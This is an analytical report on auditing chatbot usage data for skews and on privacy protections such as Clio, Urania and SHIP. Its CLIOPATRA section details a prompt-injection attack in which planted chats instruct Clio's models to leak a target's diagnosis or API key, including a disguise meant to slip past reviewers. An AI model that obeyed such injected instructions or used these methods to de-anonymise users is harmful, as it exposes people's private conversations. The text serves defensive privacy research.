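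Comparisons are more reliable than single figures when the labeller is equally accurate for both groups. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of all advice conversations and 25% of those about relationships. If the labeller had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% for both, the corrected figures would be 8% and 26%, a slightly wider gap. But if the labeller sometimes mistakes warmth for flattery, and Claude is warmer when people talk about their partners, it will raise more false alarms in those conversations and exaggerate the gap. A developer can test for this by checking the labeller's accuracy separately in each subject.

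Even errors that are equal on both sides make a change harder to detect. With a perfect labeller, it would take about 23,500 conversations from each month to detect a fault's rate doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. With the labeller in the example, the apparent rate would rise from 2.09% to 2.18%, and detecting the change would take about 420,000 conversations from each month.

### When the labeller shares the chatbot's lean

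In all five studies, the labeller came from the company whose chatbot it was judging. This creates a problem that a larger sample can't solve. Suppose a chatbot has learned to treat one party's description of a tax as the neutral one. A labeller trained on similar data may not flag that description as one-sided. It might still catch open campaigning for the same party, so its overall sensitivity could look high even though it misses the subtler skew almost every time. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then use a sensitivity that is too high for the subtler skew and underestimate how often that skew occurs.

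Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in Claude's answers because its training emphasises it. Helpfulness was the value it found most often. They add that Claude may also understand the answers better because a related model wrote them, so the effect on accuracy could go either way. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors, but the grader was GPT-5 thinking, so some of the improvement could reflect a preference for answers like its own. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers written to the company's own standard of objectivity, and even those did not receive a perfect score.

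One remedy is using a labeller from another company. Eloundou and colleagues tried this on public chats, where people had also rated pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes. The table gives the correlation between each labeller's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Labeller | Women and men | Asian and white | Black and white | Hispanic and white |
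|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The researchers conclude that labelling models from outside OpenAI did not agree with people substantially more than OpenAI's own did. That holds for gender, but Meta's largest model did much better than OpenAI's on the comparison between Hispanic and white names. The samples were small (50 pairs for gender), so this could be partly luck. Meta's smallest model did badly throughout, so a model from outside OpenAI is not necessarily a good labeller.

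A developer can run one of Meta's downloadable Llama models on its own machines, so this remedy doesn't require sending private chats to a competitor. Agreement between companies' models still doesn't prove neutrality, because they are trained on much of the same public text and may lean the same way.

People can provide a more independent check, using chats they have permission to read. When Eloundou and colleagues did this, the labeller was far too confident about subtle differences. In one case, it was 100% certain that the first of two grammar corrections used simpler language, while the human raters slightly preferred the second. Across many such pairs, its judgements of simplicity correlated at only 0.48 with theirs. For stereotypes, the researchers balanced the raters by gender or race. A study of political bias would presumably need raters from different parties, because raters have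 political leanings too.

A labeller's accuracy on public chats may not carry over to private ones. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff have permission to read the Claude chats that users send in as feedback, but these chats may contain more problems than usual.

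Another approach is to give the labeller tasks that require less judgement. A labeller that shares the chatbot's bias towards one laptop brand may not label the answer as biased, but it can still correctly report which brand the answer recommended.

When the question calls for judgement, hiding which group received which answer helps. Eloundou and colleagues initially told the labeller the groups, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often contradicted itself by calling the same pair harmful again after they swapped the groups. They then hid the groups and asked which answer, if either, a stereotype would assign to a woman or a man. They also showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer.

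Paired comparisons also miss skews that affect every user equally. If a chatbot gives everyone the same party's account of a tax, changing the user's name will not reveal the skew. To find it, a developer needs mirror-image requests, such as asking for the case for the tax and the case against it.

### What clusters can add

Open-ended facets, which Clio sorts into clusters, have weaknesses beyond those of labels with fixed answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, published in August 2026, contains the guidance it wrote for outside researchers using the tool.

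If a facet requires an answer for every conversation, the labeller will make some up. When asked what Claude did wrong, for example, it will name a fault even if Claude did nothing wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. The labeller might record that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, on the assumption that readers prefer to sit still. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations with a separate labeller first. It removed one facet from a partner's results because it suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

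Cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm. The instructions for writing them favour clear statements of harmful behaviour, so that real abuse doesn't go unnoticed, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to describe one. The descriptions can label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A facet designed to detect flattery like GPT-4o's could therefore also turn ordinary encouragement into an alarming cluster.

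Two Clio runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters, and cluster sizes can change, because the labeller may describe the same behaviour in different words each time. Clio also merges some clusters that are too small to release, which can put unrelated activities under one title. It assigns each conversation to a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics.

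Tamkin and colleagues measured Clio's accuracy on the topics of conversations. They did not validate facets that judge Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, so the published figures do not show how reliable those facets are. Anthropic tells researchers not to cite the figures in support of clusters based on such facets. It recommends using fixed labels to measure prevalence, and clusters to understand what each category contains.

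The disempowerment study partly followed this approach before Anthropic published it. Sharma and colleagues used fixed ratings to select the troubling conversations and clustered only those. But they then had a model sort 132 cluster descriptions, covering 7,200 conversations, by how Claude might have distorted the user's view of reality. They concluded that flattering agreement was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare. This ranking deserves less confidence than the ratings because it depends on how the clusters were described and how large they were.

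The clusters were more useful for exposing a mistake in the ratings. One rating was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, for instance by calling it "Master". Some of the clusters instead contained users who insisted that Claude call *them* "Master". The labeller had detected that one side was commanding the other, but not which side. The percentages alone would not have revealed this error.

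## Can the published summaries expose a person?

Developers protect the people behind published clusters mainly by removing identifying details and dropping small clusters. Both lower the risk without eliminating it, because a description may still reveal something about a user to someone who already knows a few facts about them.

### Ordinary traits as identifiers

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census data that date of birth, sex and postcode together single out 87% of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63%. On either figure, removing the names from medical records that include these details leaves most patients identifiable to anyone who already knows the same details about them.

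Sweeney used these details to find the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts. She could have had the wrong man, since someone else might have shared all three. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) puts her chance of being right at 77%. If the records had also listed his number of children (five), her chance would have been 99.8%. The researchers estimated that 15 such traits would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. They also concluded that releasing only a small random sample of the records gives little protection.

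People mention traits like these in passing when they talk to a chatbot, and language models have made it cheap to look those traits up. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had held with professionals, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave a model with web search the 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to discuss a published work. The model found the work in six cases. Some were dissertations, which have one author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

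Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches. They couldn't tell how many people they had missed, so they also created 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. They then masked the names in a sample of the interviews in which models could identify the person, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. The rate is probably lower for ordinary users, because everyone in the test had described themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about their work.

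Each of these records was about one person. A cluster description covers dozens or hundreds of people, and most of the personal details are gone by the time a model writes it.

### What a minimum group size leaves open

A large group protects its members only if they differ in whatever the description reveals. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster that covers one recognisable local congregation. If the description mentioned debt problems, it would cast suspicion on every member, however large the congregation.

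Percentages can also reveal a group that the system has suppressed. In another of Anthropic's examples, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so a reader can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to something worse, such as identifying the user.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a minimum cluster size and redaction together. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted traceable text, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each by quoting examples from it. Planted text appeared in 52 clusters, and 50 of their summaries (96.2%) repeated some of it. Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran a filter that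 deleted anything resembling an email address, a phone number, a ZIP code or the planted text. None of the 32 remaining summaries repeated any planted text.

The design made both results likely. A summary that quotes chats will often include a secret if most of the chats contain one, and Mehta had given the filter a description of the secrets. The minimum cluster size probably did little to prevent leaks. All 32 surviving clusters contained planted text, so if the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of them had leaked before Mehta added the filter. The minimum size also removed 41% of the clusters, which makes it harder to find a skew that affects a small group.

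CanaryBench shows that summaries shouldn't quote users. It doesn't measure how often Clio leaks, because Clio's descriptions are paraphrases of paraphrases. Mehta counted only exact copies of the planted text. He points out that a filter that looks for exact copies would miss a description of, say, a developer from Palo Alto who wrote about their startup on a certain date. The test also had no attacker trying to make the system leak.

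### An attack that plants chats

Annamalai and colleagues published such an attack, CLIOPATRA, in March 2026 and revised the paper for NeurIPS later that year. Suppose an attacker wants to know what illness a certain man has. The attacker knows his age, sex and one symptom, and suspects that he has discussed them with Claude.

The attacker opens some accounts and plants chats that mention the same age, sex and symptom as the man's chat. Their embeddings are close to that of his chat, so Clio may put them all in one cluster. The planted chats also contain instructions aimed at the language models inside Clio, a technique called prompt injection. It works because a model can follow an instruction in the text it is processing as if it came from its operator. These instructions make the cluster's description include any medical history found in the chats.

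The number of planted chats matters too. If Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49. Clio discards these on their own but releases the cluster if the man's chat brings it to 50. The minimum size was supposed to hide him among other people, but the attacker wrote the other 49 chats and left the diagnosis out of them. A diagnosis in the description therefore almost certainly belongs to the man.

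The researchers tested this on a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They had Claude write 100 medical chats from invented patient records covering 47 diseases. In each run, they hid one of these chats among 1,000 real ones from WildChat and tried to extract the disease. They repeated the test with four model families running the copy of Clio. For comparison, a model given only the age, sex and symptom, and no summaries, guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

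| Models running Clio | Correct when the attacker always answers | Answers given when the attacker may abstain | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma (Google) | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama (Meta) | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The first column includes lucky guesses, so the second is a better measure of what the summaries revealed. With Claude, the attacker could read the diagnosis from the summaries for 17 of the 100 chats and made no mistakes. With only 17 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 16%.

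The paper's abstract says that the attack works in "up to 65%" of cases, but the highest success rate in the revised tables is 81%. The 65% seems to be the share of chats for which the cautious attacker gave an answer with Qwen. The equivalent share is 17% for Claude, the model family Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for.

The attack depends on Clio's first step including the disease in its summary of the chat. Claude 3 Haiku included it for 49% of the target chats. Its instructions to leave out identifying details don't mention illnesses.

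Larger datasets made the attack much harder, because the planted chats were less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one, the share of diagnoses extracted fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% figure is based on two of the 100 target chats, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. The studies in Anthropic's pilot were larger, at about 250,000 conversations each.

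The experiments also guaranteed that the target's chat was in the data, whereas a real study takes a random sample. If a study sampled one conversation in a thousand, the man's chat would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, and the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. If the attack succeeded 2% of the time when his chat was included, the chance of exposing him would be about one in 50,000. An attacker who didn't care whom they exposed could try many targets at once, but the researchers have not tested that.

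### Why the privacy grader missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's privacy grader out of the main experiment and tested it separately. They gave the grader 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a diagnosis, and it flagged none of them. More than half received a 5, the safest score. Using the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader made no difference.

The grader had done far better in Anthropic's own test, but for that test Tamkin and colleagues had inserted details such as names, addresses and financial information, which can identify a person on their own. The grader passed the medical descriptions because they contained no names or places and because many people share an age, a sex and an illness. That is a fair reading of the five-point scale, which doesn't account for a reader who already knows whom they are looking for.

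An age and a disease arguably aren't private information as Clio's instructions define it, but the researchers reply that Anthropic claimed broader protection than that. They also tested the attack on 100 chats about building an app, each containing a company's name and an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service. With Claude models, the attack recovered the key from 56 of the chats. But these chats were unusually easy targets because each included a request for the name and the key to appear unchanged.

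A person reviewing the descriptions might notice a cluster about one patient's symptoms. The researchers therefore made a disguised version of the attack, in which the description looks like a request for help with a paper on covid-19 and a second disease, which is the target's diagnosis. With Claude, this worked for 25 of the 100 chats, compared with 26 for the undisguised version. About 15% of the disguised descriptions still contained an age, a sex or a symptom. The researchers did not test the disguise on human reviewers, so they can only guess whether it would fool people.

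### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial College audit

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. In August 2026, along with the results of its pilot, Anthropic published a threat model, which sets out the attackers and harms that its data releases should withstand. It lists four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it
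- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- attributing a fact to the members of a small, identifiable group
- linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public.

An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Anthropic considers it much worse to narrow a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people than to do the same with a cluster about swimming. It assumes the attacker is a competent outsider who knows how Clio works, has read everything Anthropic published about the study, and can use the web and the best AI models.

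Anthropic gave an earlier version of this document and the clusters it planned to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab specialises in attacking systems designed to protect privacy, and one of its members, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, co-wrote the 2019 study of re-identification. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more. According to Anthropic, they identified no users and found no violation of the threat model.

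The testers did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated phrases distinctive of that software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the testers couldn't connect the cluster to any of them. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to copy distinctive wording, and run the testers' method on future releases itself.

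The audit's clear advantage over CLIOPATRA is that it used the real descriptions Anthropic was about to publish. It is good evidence that a skilled reader could not easily identify anyone in that release. But the testers received finished clusters, so they could not plant chats before Clio ran.

Anthropic considered attacks that use planted chats and judged them impractical. It publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats or what question Clio would be used to answer. The chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and get past the automated grader and staff who read every description. Anthropic calls this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Its threat model also covers chats planted to distort a study's findings, but as a research integrity problem.

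### The attackers' answer

In their revised paper, Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. The audit's threat model covers an outsider who plants chats without knowing the study's design, and a malicious researcher who knows the design but can only try to misuse the questions. It omits a researcher who plants chats or tells an acquaintance when and how to plant them. Anthropic says in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that it hopes to expand the programme, which would give more people knowledge of a study's design.

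A partner in a study might guess roughly when conversations will be sampled, which is a real gap in the protection. In the pilot, for example, Anthropic chose dates on either side of a model release so that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could compare usage before and after. Random sampling would still be the biggest obstacle to an attack. The researchers accept that an attacker might have to insert millions of conversations, but they cite a September 2026 report by Anthropic as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale.

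The higher minimum cluster size that Anthropic plans would help by making the target's summary less likely to reach the model that writes the cluster's description. An attacker could still meet a minimum of 500 by planting 499 chats. But in the 2024 design, the model reads only 50 summaries from inside the cluster, so the target's would have a one-in-ten chance of being among them.

For now, the attack seems unlikely to expose a chosen person in a large release. Most of the protection comes from the size of the dataset and the attacker's ignorance of when sampling takes place, not from redaction, the minimum size or the grader. A more decisive test would let outside testers plant chats on the live system during a study, with volunteers' chats as the targets. Neither the audit nor CLIOPATRA did this.

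Developers could avoid publishing free text and release only the totals from fixed labels, which are often enough to measure a skew. Such totals leave no description for an attacker to manipulate, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that they can still leak private information. OpenAI's system reports nothing about groups of fewer than 100 users. However, an attacker who controls 99 accounts in a group of 100, and knows how the labeller classified each of them, could subtract those 99 labels from the published total to find the remaining person's label. Annamalai and colleagues have not tried this attack on OpenAI's system. The subtraction works because the total is exact. Urania, which adds random noise to its counts, held up much better against CLIOPATRA than Clio's grader did.

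## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it hide?

If a developer adds a random number to each total before publishing it, an attacker who subtracts one total from another gets only an approximate answer. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of how much randomness is enough. Developers can apply it to single counts, clusters or whole tables.

### The definition

Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes Marta's chat about laptops and the other doesn't. A publishing method M, which has some randomness built in, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for every such pair and every possible set of results E:

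Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for chatbot conversations. It means that whatever the developer publishes would have been almost as likely without Marta's chat. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much her chat can change that likelihood. Her chat can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and 148 times at ε = 5. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for results that exceed the limit. In their tests of SHIP, Chen and colleagues set δ to about one in 92,000 for a collection of 10,000 chats.

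Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Marta's chat is in the data. If δ is zero, a release at ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 23%. At ε = 5 the limit is 94%, so the guarantee is already weak.

The limit holds no matter what an attacker already knows or who wrote the other chats. It therefore holds even when the attacker planted some of those chats, a tactic that got around Clio's minimum cluster size.

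Differential privacy doesn't cover facts that would come out the same with or without Marta's conversations. If a developer publishes that most bakers who use its chatbot worry about debt, people may suspect that Marta does too, even if she has never used it. Measuring a systematic skew depends on this gap, because a skew is also a fact about many conversations that no single one changes much. But the gap also means that differential privacy wouldn't stop a developer from publishing that a recognisable congregation has debt problems, if enough of its members had mentioned them.

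Differential privacy also applies only to the outputs a system releases. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not address the risks of collecting everyone's chats in one place.

### Noise on a count

The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to protect a count, and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) applies it to text collections. The mechanism adds to the count a random number z from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The scale b equals Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one protected unit can change the count.

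If the unit is one conversation, Δ is 1. Marta's chat raises the true count by 1, so the noise has to be 1 lower to produce the same published number. A shift of 1 changes the density by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε, as the definition requires.

The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × Δ/ε, or about 1.4 when Δ and ε are both 1. Suppose a developer has 20,000 answers in which its chatbot chose between options A and B. If the chatbot were equally likely to choose either, chance alone would give the number of A answers a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 71, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would make no practical difference.

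But someone who asks about A and B in 50 separate chats can change the count by 50. Protecting all of that user's chats means setting Δ to 50, which raises the noise to about 71, as large as the sampling error. Together they come to about 100, which raises the number of answers needed to detect a 51% lean from 19,600 to roughly 32,000.

The unit of privacy is what a developer chooses to protect, either a conversation or a user. The table shows the smallest lean towards A that the developer could detect with each unit, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before.

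| Relevant answers | No noise | ε = 1, one conversation protected | ε = 1, a user with up to 50 conversations protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 64% | undetectable |
| 2,000 | 53% | 53% | 60% |
| 20,000 | 51% | 51% | 51.4% |
| 2,000,000 | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of answers, so a skew that affects a large population is still detectable under the stricter protection, but a skew confined to a small group may not be. If only 100 relevant answers went to people writing in Singaporean English, the chatbot could recommend A to every one of them and the user-level count would not reveal it.

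A developer can reduce the noise by lowering the cap on what each user contributes. Razeghi's user-level tests set the cap at 1, which brings the noise back to 1.4. Someone with 50 relevant chats then counts as much as someone with one, so the result describes how the chatbot treats people rather than what share of conversations leans towards A. That may be the better measure for many skews, but the two measures differ if the chatbot treats heavy users differently.

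Every published number also uses up some of the privacy budget. If a developer asks 100 questions about the same conversations and wants a total ε of 1, each question gets 0.01. The noise on each count is then 141 when the unit is a conversation, and detecting a 51% lean takes about 51,000 answers. When the unit is a user with up to 50 conversations, it takes about two million. Developers can reduce the noise by drawing it from a Gaussian distribution and allowing a small δ, as Chen and colleagues do. The noise on each count then grows with the square root of the number of questions, so it is ten times as large for 100 questions as for one, instead of 100 times.

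Several counts can share one ε if each conversation affects only one of them. Each answer favours A, B or neither, so a single ε covers all three counts. The same is true of monthly counts if the unit of protection is a conversation, because each conversation falls into one month. But if the unit is a user, someone who returns every month appears in all twelve releases, and an ε of 1 per release adds up to 12 over the year.

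This noise is easier to account for than a labeller's mistakes because the developer knows its exact distribution and can publish it, so readers can include it in the margin of error. Differential privacy does not correct the labels.

### How Urania makes clusters private

Urania, which Google researchers presented in 2025, is designed to keep Clio's ability to find unexpected topics while adding noise to everything that leaves the private data.

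Like Clio, it first turns a short summary of each chat into an embedding. It then goes through four steps:

1. A noisy version of k-means chooses the cluster centres. It outputs only the centres, because a list of which chat belongs to which cluster would change whenever a chat was added. Inside the system, software assigns each chat to its nearest centre.
2. Urania counts the chats in each cluster, adds noise, and drops clusters whose noisy count falls below a threshold.
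3. For a sample of the chats in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone, without seeing any chats or summaries.

The proof that the whole system is private adds up the privacy loss from these steps. The centres, the sizes and the keyword counts each have their own ε. The keyword counts for all clusters share one ε because each chat belongs to a single cluster. Writing the descriptions adds no privacy loss, since a computation that uses only already-protected results can't reveal more about a chat than those results do. The total ε is therefore the sum of these three values, and δ comes from the clustering alone.

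The keyword list needs protection too. Developers can build it from public chats without using any of the privacy budget. If they build it from the private chats, they have to add noise to the count for each candidate word and keep only the words that occur in enough conversations, which uses more ε.

The proof holds even if none of the models follows its instructions. A planted chat might trick the model into choosing odd keywords for that chat, but the chat can still raise the counts of at most five words, each by one. In Clio, by contrast, a planted instruction could reach the model that writes the description.

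### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on the same public collection of chats, then measured what share of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. The share was 91% with no privacy noise. With noise, it was 72% at a total ε of 17, 46% at 14, 27% at 8 and 8% at 5, where each total includes the budget for the keyword list. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of these privacy settings to 300 at the strongest.

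So Urania lost most of its topics before the guarantee became strong. The researchers mainly blame the private clustering, which found fewer usable centres as the noise increased and placed some centres so badly that no chats were assigned to them. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. A developer with far more chats should do better, because the noise would be small relative to each cluster, but topics that few people raise would still be the most likely to disappear.

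The result Google Research stresses is more encouraging, since models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries to those from the copy of Clio up to 70% of the time. But when a model scored each set separately for how well it described the chats, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would have noticed such losses more readily than the models did.

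This loss can hide a skew from an auditor entirely. If a chatbot served Russian speakers badly, nobody could discover it from Urania's title for the cluster. Adding the names of languages, parties and brands to the keyword list would help, but someone would have to anticipate which names to include.

### How well Urania resists attack

Google's own test provides only weak evidence that Urania leaks less than the copy of Clio. The researchers hid one sensitive chat among 99 ordinary ones in half of 200 runs, then tried to tell from the summaries which runs contained it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. Google Research describes this as evidence of significantly stronger protection, but with 200 runs each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

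Annamalai and colleagues ran a more demanding test, CLIOPATRA, against a worst-case version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of the diseases the attacker was looking for. Depending on which models ran Urania, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were correct at ε = 25, and between 58% and 100% at ε = 50. In the same test against Clio, every answer was correct. Urania did better because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker couldn't rely on it.

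Both settings are far too weak for real use, as Annamalai and colleagues say. They chose these settings to compare Urania with Clio's privacy grader. At ε = 25, the definition allows one chat to make a result up to 72 billion times as likely, so it guarantees almost no privacy. The noise still hid many diagnoses from this particular attack. A smaller ε should hide more and would also limit attacks that nobody has invented yet.

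The results at ε = 50 also contradict Google Research's statement that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for prompt injection to reveal sensitive data. The guarantee makes a leak less likely, by an amount that depends on ε.

### SHIP and questions about groups

Urania's clusters, like Clio's, don't show how two properties of a conversation are related. SHIP, which Chen and colleagues described in October 2026, publishes an artificial table that preserves many of these relations.

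Once SHIP has chosen its columns and categories, a labeller fills in a private table with one row per conversation. Software counts small combinations of columns, such as language by brand, and adds noise to the counts. It then generates artificial rows that reproduce the noisy counts as closely as possible. Marta's row is not in the published table, although some artificial rows may resemble it.

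Outsiders can query this table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget, because the noise is already in the table. This is a large advantage over using some of the budget for each question. However, the answers are reliable only for relations that the artificial rows preserve. A table that preserves the relation between language and brand, and between brand and type of business, may still be wrong about how all three relate.

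SHIP can also describe a chatbot's answers. In the tests, one column recorded how the assistant responded, such as by answering directly or asking the user to clarify. A developer could compare that column across languages to see whether some users got more help than others.

The researchers tested the method with 300 questions about each of two collections of chats. A model answered the questions using only what each system had released, and another model marked its answers. At ε = 1, the model answered 63% of the questions about WildChat correctly using SHIP's table and 6% using Urania's clusters. On artificial chats, for which the true figures were known, the scores were 71% and 3%.

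The comparison favours SHIP because its designers built it for questions like these, while Urania is meant for exploration. The reference answers also came from three-level categories like SHIP's. SHIP's scores with a looser privacy budget are more informative. They were slightly lower, at 59% and 67% for ε = 10, so most of its remaining errors probably came from sorting the conversations into categories rather than from privacy noise.

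SHIP can drop small groups before it builds the table. To find categories, it counts the chats in each candidate category, adds noise with standard deviation σ, and keeps the categories whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. For the 10,000 artificial chats at ε = 1, with four columns and three levels of categories, the published settings imply a σ of about 21 and a threshold of about 106 (1 + 5σ). A category would need roughly 1% of all the chats to have an even chance of appearing, and one with 50 chats would almost never appear.

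SHIP partly makes up for this by using a model to generate a list of likely categories without access to the chats. The model might include Singaporean English based on general knowledge, or an analyst could add it by hand. The loss therefore mainly affects small groups that neither the model nor the analyst includes.

All the systems tested, including SHIP, also failed on very detailed questions, such as what share of web development requests concerned building the visible parts of a site (the answer was 6.7%). SHIP did poorly on questions about the order in which topics came up, because it treated each complete sequence as a category, and most long sequences are rare. It would probably have similar trouble detecting a chatbot that became more flattering during a conversation, unless the analyst reduced the change to a simple label.

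### Semantic plans and comparisons over time

SHIP and Urania both learn at least some of their categories from the data, which makes their results hard to compare from one month to the next. Razeghi's method, published in September 2026, fixes the list of concepts before it processes any private text. The developer can create the list from public data or from a separate set of conversations.

Each text then gets a total weight of at most 1, split among a few concepts (three in the main tests). If a complaint is about a wrong entry on a credit report and a rude phone call, each might get half the weight. The system adds up the weights for each concept, adds noise and publishes the ten heaviest concepts with their noisy totals, a list Razeghi calls a semantic plan. A model turns the plan into a written summary, and a program rejects any draft that mentions a concept, figure or ranking the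 plan doesn't support.

That last check addresses a problem that differential privacy doesn't solve. A model that sees only protected figures can still misreport them. But the program compares the summary with the plan, not with the original texts, so it can't catch a text that the system assigned to the wrong concept.

Razeghi tested the method on financial complaints and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chatbot conversations. When the system protected all of a reviewer's texts together, the published plans still kept almost all of the weight of the true top ten concepts. An extra concept that Razeghi planted in the complaints or reviews rarely appeared in the plan when only a few texts supported it, and appeared more often as the number of supporting texts grew.

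A developer looking for skews would have to adapt this design. The weights don't show how many conversations involve each concept, because a conversation that touches on three concepts counts only partly towards each. A top ten would also leave out most small parties and brands. Some versions of the method add noise to every concept's weight before choosing the top ten, so the developer could publish the whole noisy list without further loss of privacy. If "recommended the Birch" were a fixed yes-or-no concept, the list would be a private version of OpenAI's fixed labels, and outsiders could track it from month to month.

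### Google's study of 2.1 million image conversations

Google has used Urania on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied how people use Gemini to make and edit pictures. They selected 2.1 million conversations from 90 days in early 2026, in five categories such as marketing and education. Urania sorted them into about 800 clusters, and a labeller answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the user wanted people in the picture. No researcher looked at a prompt or an image.

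The study reports a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0, for everything it published. At that level, including any one conversation makes any result at most 1.04 times as likely. This guarantee is far stricter than those in Google's 2025 tests, where Urania lost most of its topics at ε = 5.

Part of the explanation is subsampling, in which each conversation has the same small chance, r, of being included. If a chat has only a 1% chance of being in the sample, then 99 times out of 100 it can't affect the results at all. Chen and colleagues give the formula for the overall budget, where ε_sub is the budget that applies within the sample:

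ε = ln(1 + r × (e^(ε_sub) − 1))

An overall ε of 0.04 allows an ε_sub of about 1.6 at a sampling rate of 1%, and about 3.7 at a rate of 0.1%. Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't state the rate, so outsiders can't work out how much noise the figures contain. The stronger guarantee, the overall ε, also depends on keeping the sample secret. Against someone who knows that a particular chat was included, only the weaker ε_sub applies.

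The unit of privacy in the study is one conversation. Someone who edited pictures in 50 conversations during those 90 days has a combined ε of up to 2, which allows a factor of 7.4 instead of 1.04. This is still a meaningful limit, stricter than most of the single-conversation settings in the 2025 tests. But the protection weakens as a person uses the product more or appears in more of other people's conversations, as a grandmother would if her relatives all edited the same family photograph. Google also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, but it reports no minimum number of users.

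Under the privacy rules, nobody could read a sample of conversations to check the labels, so the researchers treat their figures as indications of direction and rough order. Noise also kept them from precisely comparing the language people used in different categories.

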